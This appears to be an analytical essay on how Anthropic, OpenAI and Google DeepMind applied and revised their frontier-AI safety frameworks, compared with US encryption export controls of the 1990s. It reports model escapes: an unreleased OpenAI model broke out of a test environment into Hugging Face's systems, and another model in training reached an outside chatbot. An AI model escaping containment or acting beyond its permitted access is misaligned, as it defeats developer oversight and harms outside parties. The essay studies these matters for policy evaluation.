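METR had meanwhile been making its own measurement. Its staff did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal records of benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR neither asked for nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

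Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Like the time-horizon estimates, this range awkwardly straddles the threshold, which is set at two.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. That range reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies among the test tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

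Including models from all developers brought the figure down to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make some of the apparent speed-up an error, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster. Many of the benchmarks were becoming saturated here too.

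Outsiders could not have made this estimate from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models were consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. Only the internal models made that explanation hard to sustain. METR dated each model from when most employees could use it, since an unreleased model has no other date. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

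The threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October, but considered this substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. Attribution is difficult because the same people adopt new tools, hire colleagues and have new ideas at the same time. One researcher told METR that the biggest factor was probably hiring. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but with AI they tried many more.

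In informal emoji polls on the office messaging system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure is close to the tenfold speed-up that Cotra thinks would be needed to double progress, but she chose her model's inputs partly by judgement, so the match is at best mild support.

Anthropic had the right to remove any private information from what METR published. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that such details could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder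 and its responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

Readers therefore have to trust METR, which gave them reasons both to do so and to be cautious. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and other research, before METR had reached any conclusion.

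Cotra did not work on the project or see the private evidence. The day after METR published, she compared its findings with the wording of the RSP and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She was describing the position in October, while the researchers who leaned against a crossing were judging the position by 15 July, so both judgements could be correct if the pace was rising through the summer. A more cautious reader would put less weight than she did on the central estimate of two, because the range runs from 1.3 to 3.

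### A finding in a prospectus

The public learned of Anthropic's decision from the prospectus for its share offering. In the original version, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred". On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

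In the third version, which followed on 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Anthropic also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

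In just over two weeks, Anthropic went from a general warning to a finding that it had met the threshold. Most of the evidence that METR studied dates from before that period. New forecasts or METR's reports may have changed the company's mind. Legal risk may also have contributed, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, whereas a late finding under its own voluntary policy exposes it mainly to criticism.

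Anthropic issued the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day before the finding. The company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model was not close to replacing all its researchers. The finding and the system card can both be right, because the threshold can also be met through the pace of improvement across a series of models, even if no single model meets it. In that case, no test of a single model could settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

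Relying on expectation can allow a company to trigger the safeguards in time. Anthropic noted in the prospectus that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". A benchmark score reflects research finished months earlier, so a company that waits for a clear trend in the scores will detect the change only after it has happened. But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic did not disclose which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

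This finding counts partly against premise 5 under the test set out at the start. Days before selling shares to the public, Anthropic declared that it had met its most consequential threshold, although it lacked conclusive proof and no outside body had forced it to make the declaration. But it had known since at least August that it might already have crossed it.

### What the finding changed

The finding did not require Anthropic to stop training or selling its models. Under the current RSP, the company has to delay development only if it has clear evidence of being well ahead of its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make a good case for their safety, and it cannot yet match them.

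Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's commitment for the automated-research threshold as pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of planned safety work. The company plans ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers. It aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps records of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It will also assess its models' behaviour systematically and try to become better than the outsiders it pays at finding ways around its safeguards.

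Most of this was already under way. The Roadmap included these goals in February, nine months before the finding, and Anthropic calls them public goals, not hard commitments. At this threshold, the RSP recommends much stronger protections for the whole industry, such as security against the most capable states, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations on its own. In the prospectus, the company wrote that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies and would publish more.

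Anthropic's clearest new commitment at this threshold is to have at least one independent expert review its risk reports on the progress of the planned safeguards. A separate rule requires a full review of any report that covers a "highly capable" model if the company has redacted so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated-research threshold. The November finding did not name a model, so it is unclear whether that rule now applies to Mythos 5.2 or only to some successor.

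## How companies have changed their commitments as models approached them

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, so its finding that November required little of the company. This is an example of how those who decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can also rewrite the rule.

A company can revise five parts of a commitment: the threshold, the evidence it needs, the safeguards, the conditions under which it no longer has to act, and who decides. Loosening any one of them loosens the whole commitment, so a reader who checks only the threshold could easily miss the change.

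### Telling learning from erosion

Two questions help distinguish a company that is learning from one whose commitments are eroding: whether the rule it changed would soon have forced it to do something costly, and whether it would have made the same change if no model had been near the threshold.

Timing alone proves little, because people often discover a rule's flaws when they first have to apply it. The second question therefore matters more, though nobody can answer it with certainty. It helps to ask whether the company's reason rests on something it learned after writing the rule, and whether that reason would apply equally to a distant threshold. A change is probably erosion if it came just in time to spare the company a burden and the company had known the reason for it all along.

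Such a change can still be wise. These questions help determine whether a commitment restrained the company, not whether the restraint would have done any good.

### Anthropic's smaller revisions

Anthropic's first RSP had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, which roughly means that a model could copy itself to other computers, obtain money or computing power, and keep itself running without human help. A model that reached the threshold would automatically have needed stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which would lead only to more tests and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought these abilities called for ASL-3 protection.

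That reason would apply however far away the threshold was, and Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in the same revision, so the change looks like learning. It made little difference, since the company adopted ASL-3 safeguards seven months later anyway because of the risk of biological weapons.

The October revision also loosened the rules on evidence. Besides dropping the sixfold safety buffer, Anthropic allowed six months of improvements to a trained model between full assessments, up from three. Staff had been testing so often that they had too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods, a complaint that would also have been fair if no dangerous model had been close.

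The two changes compound each other because the buffer was partly meant to cover progress between tests. As a rough guide, if time horizons double every 105 days, they grow about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.3-fold in six, so a longer interval called for a wider buffer. Anthropic instead replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how much capability further scaling and research would add. Each change was reasonable by itself, but together they made a model more likely to pass a threshold between tests.

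In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another promise, to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Less than two months later it first applied ASL-3 to a model, so the tests for the next level would have been due. The company said that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, and it promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That reason is plausible and unrelated to the timing, but the old promise was about to apply, and the new one requires less of the company.

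The revision of 14 May 2025 is harder to defend as learning. It narrowed the range of thieves that the ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to stop. The standard had previously made an explicit exception only for highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had recruited or coerced. The revision left out all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, so Anthropic no longer had to protect a model's weights against its own most skilled employees. Anthropic put the standard into force later that month.

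Anthropic argued that the main danger from biological weapons arises when many people can use an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) than through theft. It added that only a few employees could steal the weights. The argument has some force, but a company can't recall stolen weights the way it can block a jailbreak it has learned of. Only seven months earlier, Anthropic had also reviewed which attackers the standard should cover, and in the changelog it offered no new evidence for deciding differently. On both questions, this looks like erosion, though of a small part of the standard.

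### The end of the pause commitment

Version 3.0 of the RSP, published on 24 February 2026, was a far bigger change. Anthropic gave three reasons. Ambiguous test results had weakened the public case that AI was dangerous. The political climate had turned against regulation, and talk of safety had made little headway in the United States federal government. Finally, the requirements for more capable models would be very hard for a single company to meet. As an example, Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

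The first of these reasons did come from experience, as Anthropic's thresholds turned out to be much less clear than the company had expected. But this is a problem with the "if" part of the commitment, and Anthropic had already addressed it for biological weapons by adding safeguards when in doubt. Ambiguity doesn't explain why a company that is sure its model has crossed a threshold should be free to continue.

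Anthropic says it recognised when it wrote the original policy that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. It hoped that by the time these were needed, governments would see the danger and help. By 2026 they had not, and the thresholds were much closer.

If those thresholds had still been ten years away, Anthropic could have kept its promise and gone on waiting for governments. Instead it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". METR later thought it plausible that the company's models had crossed the automated-research threshold by 15 July, less than five months after the rewrite. The old rule was close to binding, and Anthropic would probably not have removed it otherwise, so by this test the removal of the pause commitment is erosion.

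In its favour, Anthropic changed its pause commitment openly. It had left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined, so it could have kept the commitment and written requirements that were easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. In the revised policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections but treats most of the harder safeguards as goals.

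Anthropic's broader defence is that if one developer stopped and the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company accepted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It gave up a definite promise because of a forecast about its rivals. The pauses that companies have announced since then lasted only weeks, too short to show whether rivals would follow a longer one.

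The charge that Anthropic broke a promise does not depend on that forecast. Researchers may have joined Anthropic because of its policy, and other developers and lawmakers built on it. Much of the policy's value came from the expectation that Anthropic would keep to it even when that became difficult. Anthropic can reply that it always called the RSP a "living document", and that it changed the rule before it had found that any model crossed a threshold requiring a halt. Anthropic broke no term of its policy, but if a company can withdraw a promise shortly before it becomes hard to keep, outsiders have less reason to rely on the next one.

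The company no longer has a duty to pause, so staff and outsiders have lost a rule they could cite if it preferred to continue. It can still pause voluntarily. In April it added to the RSP that it might consider pausing even where no rule required it, and in November it announced a six-week training pause.

### Duties that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a set of competitor clauses. The two that can require a delay apply only to models that cross the automated-research threshold.

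| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | Delay as needed until it matches their overall reduction of risk |
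| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

None of these clauses requires a delay in a close race where even one competitor has poor safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic was preparing for when it wrote them. The clauses also require clear or strong evidence about what rivals have built and how they protect it, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack. Anthropic therefore tends to have no duty to delay when it is uncertain, whereas in May 2025 uncertainty was enough for it to activate the ASL-3 safeguards.

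Google DeepMind had made its commitments conditional a year earlier. Its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, was revised in February 2025 to describe the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and to say that DeepMind's adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did the same. This exception is broader than Anthropic's because it can apply to the framework's protocols at any level of capability. DeepMind also made a collective-action argument, that safeguards at one company do little for society if others provide none. That argument was as good in 2024 as in 2025, so experience with the framework is unlikely to explain the change. It is harder to judge from outside whether the company expected to need the exception soon.

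OpenAI followed in April 2025 with *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, in which it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If it did so, it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

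OpenAI wrote this clause three months before it first treated a model as having "High" biological capability. The timing looks suspicious, but OpenAI added the safeguards for that model anyway. In September 2026, it also justified releasing Astra by the strength of its own safeguards, not by what rivals had already released. The clause does the public little harm if OpenAI never uses it, but it may still affect planning, because a team that knows a requirement could be lowered has less reason to finish expensive work on time.

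All these clauses rest on the marginal risk argument, which can be true for each company and still understate the total risk when every company uses it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent if one developer releases a dangerous model, 6 percent if two do and 6.5 percent if three do. With all three models on the market, withdrawing any one of them would reduce the risk by only half a percentage point. Each company could truthfully report that its contribution is half a point, but the three contributions would add up to only 1.5 of the 6.5 points, and no company would take responsibility for the other five.

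Anthropic's policy makes the argument somewhat harder to use. If the company relies on it while the absolute risk across the industry is high, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of proceeding, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. These steps would bring the five missing points to public attention, but they would not oblige anyone to reduce them.

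### OpenAI's first Critical model

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company's April 2025 revision also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. With the whole category removed, no later model can cross a threshold for it. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The two companies were watching much the same technology, so the evidence did not force either choice.

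*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together and praised it for covering models that act against their developers' wishes during internal use. It criticized OpenAI for generally not saying how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

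That gap became important in August 2026, when OpenAI had to apply the framework to Astra. A model counts as "Critical" for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

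On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training and said that its largest planned run remained on hold. It restarted that run ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on one test of exploit writing, and in an expert-led assessment it had found unknown flaws in a browser and used them to take control of the computer running it. OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards now "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Two days later, it released Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

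The whole process took four weeks, during which OpenAI declared that the model had crossed a threshold, accepted real delays and at first gave only a small group access to the model's strongest hacking abilities. This is better than premise 5 predicts, but OpenAI also judged for itself how much safety was enough. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, a large improvement on the 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That left other filters and investigators to catch the rest, about one request in twelve. Because no level of assurance was required, an outsider could not have said whether a figure of 80 percent would have delayed the release.

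It is also unclear how much of the delay the threshold caused. In July, another unreleased OpenAI model had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated its abilities. OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause mainly to this incident, which involved a model it had not found to be Critical. The stricter rules for Astra came from both events.

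Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI would rewrite its framework, which mostly dates from 2023, just as models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI itself used the word "evolve". The timing looks bad, but the evidence so far suggests that the company is learning from experience. The Hugging Face breach gave it a new reason to change the rules by showing that a model below the Critical level could do damage during testing. The changes OpenAI described at the time were tighter monitoring and isolation, and it assessed and released Astra under the existing framework.

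The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which applies the framework, in July, weeks before the Astra finding. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI weakened its ability to assess models when it most needed it, even though its written thresholds stayed the same.

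OpenAI set out its current practice on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its safeguards now depend heavily on the stage a model has reached. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff use the model for ordinary work, or customers use it, the company relies more on the model's own behaviour and on filters. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The fullest press account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. An internal group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

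The same account describes a halt triggered by a security incident, not a capability threshold. On 20 September, a model in training got through a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Because the escape was a definite event, OpenAI could act without first deciding whether an ability had become "significant".

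### Where the rules have become stricter

Anthropic has mostly loosened the rules for what it must do when a model becomes dangerous, and mostly tightened the rules for what it must examine, publish and let others review. Its changelog has roughly equal numbers of entries that loosen and tighten the policy, but they differ in importance. Removing the pause commitment matters more than adding several reporting rules.

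New thresholds need the same scrutiny as relaxed ones. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Adding a threshold requires little sacrifice while no model is near it, so it is weak evidence of what the company will do later. Tightening a rule when it is about to restrict the company is much better evidence. OpenAI did this with its monitoring and isolation rules of August 2026, which it imposed on its most valuable models, delaying its own research to do so.

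OpenAI has since proposed to go further. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind that regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

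Both companies have also let outsiders see more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic's external reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to anyone there. They see a nearly complete version of the risk report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether its redactions were justified. In February, Anthropic's models did not yet require such a review, but the company was already running trials.

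Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an external review of any risk report, publicly or privately, and it must approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic also committed to disclosing every redaction. The same revision reduced the number of staff who see the unredacted report. Previously all employees with ordinary clearance could read it, and now the company must show it to at least 200. Anthropic cited its growth and the need to protect sensitive information. But it also relies on employees to object if the public version is misleading, and fewer of them can now compare that version with the full report.

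None of this gives an outsider the power to keep a rule in place. Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. The company has promised to try not to weaken its safety goals merely because it cannot meet them, but it could amend that promise through the same process.

Legislation has so far done little to change this. California and the European Union now expect large developers to publish safety frameworks, and both companies address those duties in separate documents. OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law currently requires, and these are the practices a company is freest to drop. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for safety standards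 that all developers would share, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Anthropic had taken a similar view in February, when it wrote that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

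## Export controls on cryptography: an exact threshold under commercial pressure

When an AI company is late to find that it has crossed a capability threshold, or rewrites the rule, it is hard to tell whether it was responding to the money at stake or was unable to measure the capability. United States export controls on encryption help to separate the two explanations. In the 1990s, American firms could sell mass-market encryption software abroad without a special licence only if its keys were no longer than a set number of bits. Anyone could check the length of a key, and the government enforced the limit. The government still raised the limit from 40 bits to 56, and in January 2000, seven and a half years after setting it, removed it for most buyers.

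### What one more bit is worth

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of 0s and 1s, called bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If the scrambling method has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try keys until one works, which is called a brute-force search. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values and a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion (2⁵⁶), so searching for the longer key takes 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as much work.

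Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, estimated what such a search would cost with the chips of the day:

| Attacker's equipment | Average time to find a 40-bit key | Average time to find a 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| One programmable chip, $400 | 5 hours | 37 years |
| 25 programmable chips, $10,000 | 12 minutes | 18 months |
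| Programmable chips, $300,000 | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| Custom chips, $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| Custom chips, $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

(The 37 years is five hours multiplied by 65,536.) They recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, so a company that sold 40-bit software was weakening its product on purpose.

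The estimates also go out of date at a predictable rate. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, a key of fixed length loses the equivalent of one bit of protection in that time.

### The 40-bit limit

Until 1983, every export of cryptography from the United States needed its own licence from the State Department, because the law treated cryptography as a weapon. The fullest account of the system is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by a committee of sixteen, thirteen of whom had security clearances. According to the report, the controls were meant to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption, which makes it harder for the National Security Agency (NSA) to read foreign communications, and to let the government watch and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials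 accepted that their ability to intercept messages would decline in the long run whatever they did.

On 17 July 1992, the Bush administration reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, an industry group. According to Reason's *Code Words* (1992), the association thought that annual sales of encryption software could exceed $5 billion within five years. Companies could now export mass-market programs that used either of two named ciphers with a 40-bit key. A further condition limited the public keys that two computers use to agree on a secret key to 512 bits. (Public keys have to be much longer than secret ones because there are faster ways to break them than trying every possibility.)

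The test for these products was more mechanical than any AI framework's method for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. The State Department sent the seller test data and a random key. The seller encrypted the data with its product and returned the result. If the result matched the known answer, the product qualified.

The 40-bit limit was much less scientific than the test. The committee could find no analytical basis for it and thought it was most likely a political compromise. There is no conspicuous break between 40 bits and 41 of the kind Schelling looked for. Garfinkel reported in *NSA allows encryption* that critics already considered 40 bits inadequate when the agreement was made.

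Above 40 bits, the rules were less clear. Officials decided case by case, often for classified reasons, and companies had no independent body to appeal to. The government also claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but let users plug it in. Companies told the committee that they stayed well away from these vague boundaries. Vagueness made them more cautious because the government settled the doubtful cases, whereas a vague threshold in an AI company's own framework leaves the company room to continue. At the exact 40-bit line, companies went as far as the rule allowed. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, and although American customers could replace it with a stronger one, many were unlikely to do so.

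### Three broken keys and a disputed bill

In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of INRIA, a French research institute, recovered a 40-bit key that protected a test order to Netscape's online shop. The search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer. A year later, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 networked computers.

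The NSA learned nothing new from these demonstrations, but they changed what customers would buy. A useful export limit had to allow keys that an intelligence agency could break but a criminal could not. By 1995, a student with access to idle machines could break a 40-bit key, so the 40-bit limit no longer met that requirement.

Companies said the limit was costing them sales, and one firm reported losing a third of its revenue. Lost sales were hard to count, however, because a foreign customer who never invited an American company to bid left no record, and one who chose a rival might have done so because of price. The committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, with estimates ranging from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. National security officials thought the industry's figures were greatly exaggerated. They also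 pointed out that they approved nearly every application, but companies replied that officials had warned them in advance not to apply. In fiscal year 1999, the government approved encryption exports worth about $3.7 billion and refused only about $13 million worth, but these figures also leave out exports for which companies never applied.

The evidence on foreign competition was mixed too. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The committee read brochures for some of the foreign ones and found serious weaknesses. One British product accepted a single-character key. A government study found no foreign-made general-purpose software with built-in encryption. Companies, however, were worried about future foreign products rather than the current ones that officials looked at.

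The National Research Council committee recommended making products with 56-bit keys easy to export. These products would use the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the government had adopted in the 1970s and banks relied on. The committee thought DES was likely to be "good enough" for most purposes for another decade. It also wanted the limit to rise periodically as technology improved. Keeping some controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt.

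### Fifty-six bits in return for a promise

The Clinton administration raised the limit to 56 bits later in 1996, but in return it wanted products with key recovery, which would let officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's cooperation or knowledge. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule that took effect on 30 December, a company could export 56-bit products without key recovery if it submitted a satisfactory plan to build or market products with it. The company had to renew this permission every six months by meeting milestones in its plan, and the arrangement would end after two years.

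This was an if-then commitment with the order reversed. The company could sell the stronger product at once and owed the safeguard later.

President Clinton signed the executive order behind the rule on 15 November. It declared that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and it removed encryption from the legal provisions that would have made foreign supply a reason to relax the controls. It also kept questions about foreign supply out of the courts, on the grounds that they involved classified information. The government had thus formally ruled out the marginal risk argument, which AI companies have kept available to themselves. Yet Clinton (1996), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, gave the importance of the encryption market to the American economy as one reason for moving the controls from the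 State Department to the Commerce Department. The commercial argument still influenced policy, though exporters could not use it in individual cases.

### From 56 bits to any length

In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, broke a 56-bit DES key with a machine it had built in less than a year for under $250,000. The machine tested more than 88 billion keys a second, and EFF announced that it found the right one after 56 hours, having tried only about a quarter of the possible keys. On average, it would have needed 4.7 days for a 56-bit key and about six seconds for a 40-bit key. Six months later, the machine worked with nearly 100,000 ordinary computers to find another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF (1999).

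Both expert forecasts from 1996 were wrong, in opposite directions. The National Research Council's committee had expected only the most determined and best-funded organisations to manage such an attack within ten years, but a campaign group did it in two. Blaze and colleagues had expected a $300,000 machine to need three hours on average, but the machine that was built cost slightly less and was nearly 40 times slower. Everyone agreed on how long the key was but not on how much protection that length gave, so an exact threshold could determine whether a product exceeded the limit but not where the limit should be.

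The administration announced a new policy in September 1998, and the resulting rule (Federal Register, 1998) took effect on 31 December, the day the two-year arrangement ended. The government dropped the key recovery plans and six-monthly reviews and let companies export most 56-bit products to all but seven countries after a technical review. It could instead have gone back to 40 bits for companies that had not delivered key recovery.

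The same rule allowed keys of any length for a growing list of customers. Banks had long been exempt, because even the NSA's defenders wanted the financial system to be secure. The government now redefined "financial institution" to include insurance companies, and it also exempted medical users and online merchants, though merchants could use the products only for buying and selling. Each new exemption resembled an existing one, so the limit came to cover fewer customers even though the rule still specified an exact key length.

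Meanwhile the United States had been trying to persuade its allies to adopt similar limits. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which then had 33 member states, coordinates controls on weapons and on goods with military uses. At a meeting in Vienna in December 1998, its members lifted controls on products with keys of up to 56 bits and imposed them for the first time on mass-market software above 64 bits. In the Commerce Department's *U.S. Applauds Agreement on Encryption in International Export Control* (1998), an American official welcomed the deal for "leveling the playing field" for exporters. *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998) records that the German government was just as pleased, because the members had not accepted key recovery. In its *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998), the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees technical standards for the internet,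 deplored the new limit on mass-market software.

The 64-bit limit did not last long in the United States. In September 1999, the administration announced that it would allow exports of any key length to most users, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put this into effect on 14 January 2000. Companies still had to submit products for technical review, foreign governments still needed licences for some of them, and the seven countries Washington listed as sponsors of terrorism remained excluded. In 2002, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the lighter rules for mass-market goods to products above 64 bits. It later abolished the obsolete special permission for key recovery.

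### What moved the line

The government never said how much weight it gave to each reason for relaxing the controls, but the timing suggests the main pressures:

| Date | Change | Likely main pressures |
|---|---|---|
| July 1992 | 40-bit mass-market software becomes exportable | Expected sales |
| December 1996 | 56 bits, in return for key-recovery plans | Public breaks of 40-bit keys, lost sales |
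| December 1998 | 56 bits without such plans, any length for some customers | The EFF machine, online commerce, allies' refusal of key recovery |
| January 2000 | Any length for most customers | Foreign competition, lost sales, a court defeat |

In February 1995, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In April 1996, a federal judge, Marilyn Patel, refused to dismiss the suit and held that source code counted as speech under the First Amendment. The government drafted its December 1996 rule with this argument in mind. Under the rule, the government controlled software for what it could do on a computer, not for the ideas it expressed. The rule exempted source code in a printed book but controlled the same code on a disk. An appeals court panel nevertheless ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, four months before the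 administration announced its final retreat. The court agreed to rehear the case, so the ruling was not final, but the government had reason to fear losing its controls altogether.

By a rough calculation, cheaper computers account for only a small part of this loosening. If they offset one bit of key length every 18 months, breaking a 43-bit key at the end of 1996 would have cost about the same as breaking a 40-bit key in July 1992. The government could therefore have kept exported products equally easy to read by raising the limit by three bits. It raised the limit by sixteen, which made each search 8,192 times harder than a three-bit increase would have. By January 2000, cheaper computing would have justified a limit of 45 bits, but the government allowed keys of any length.

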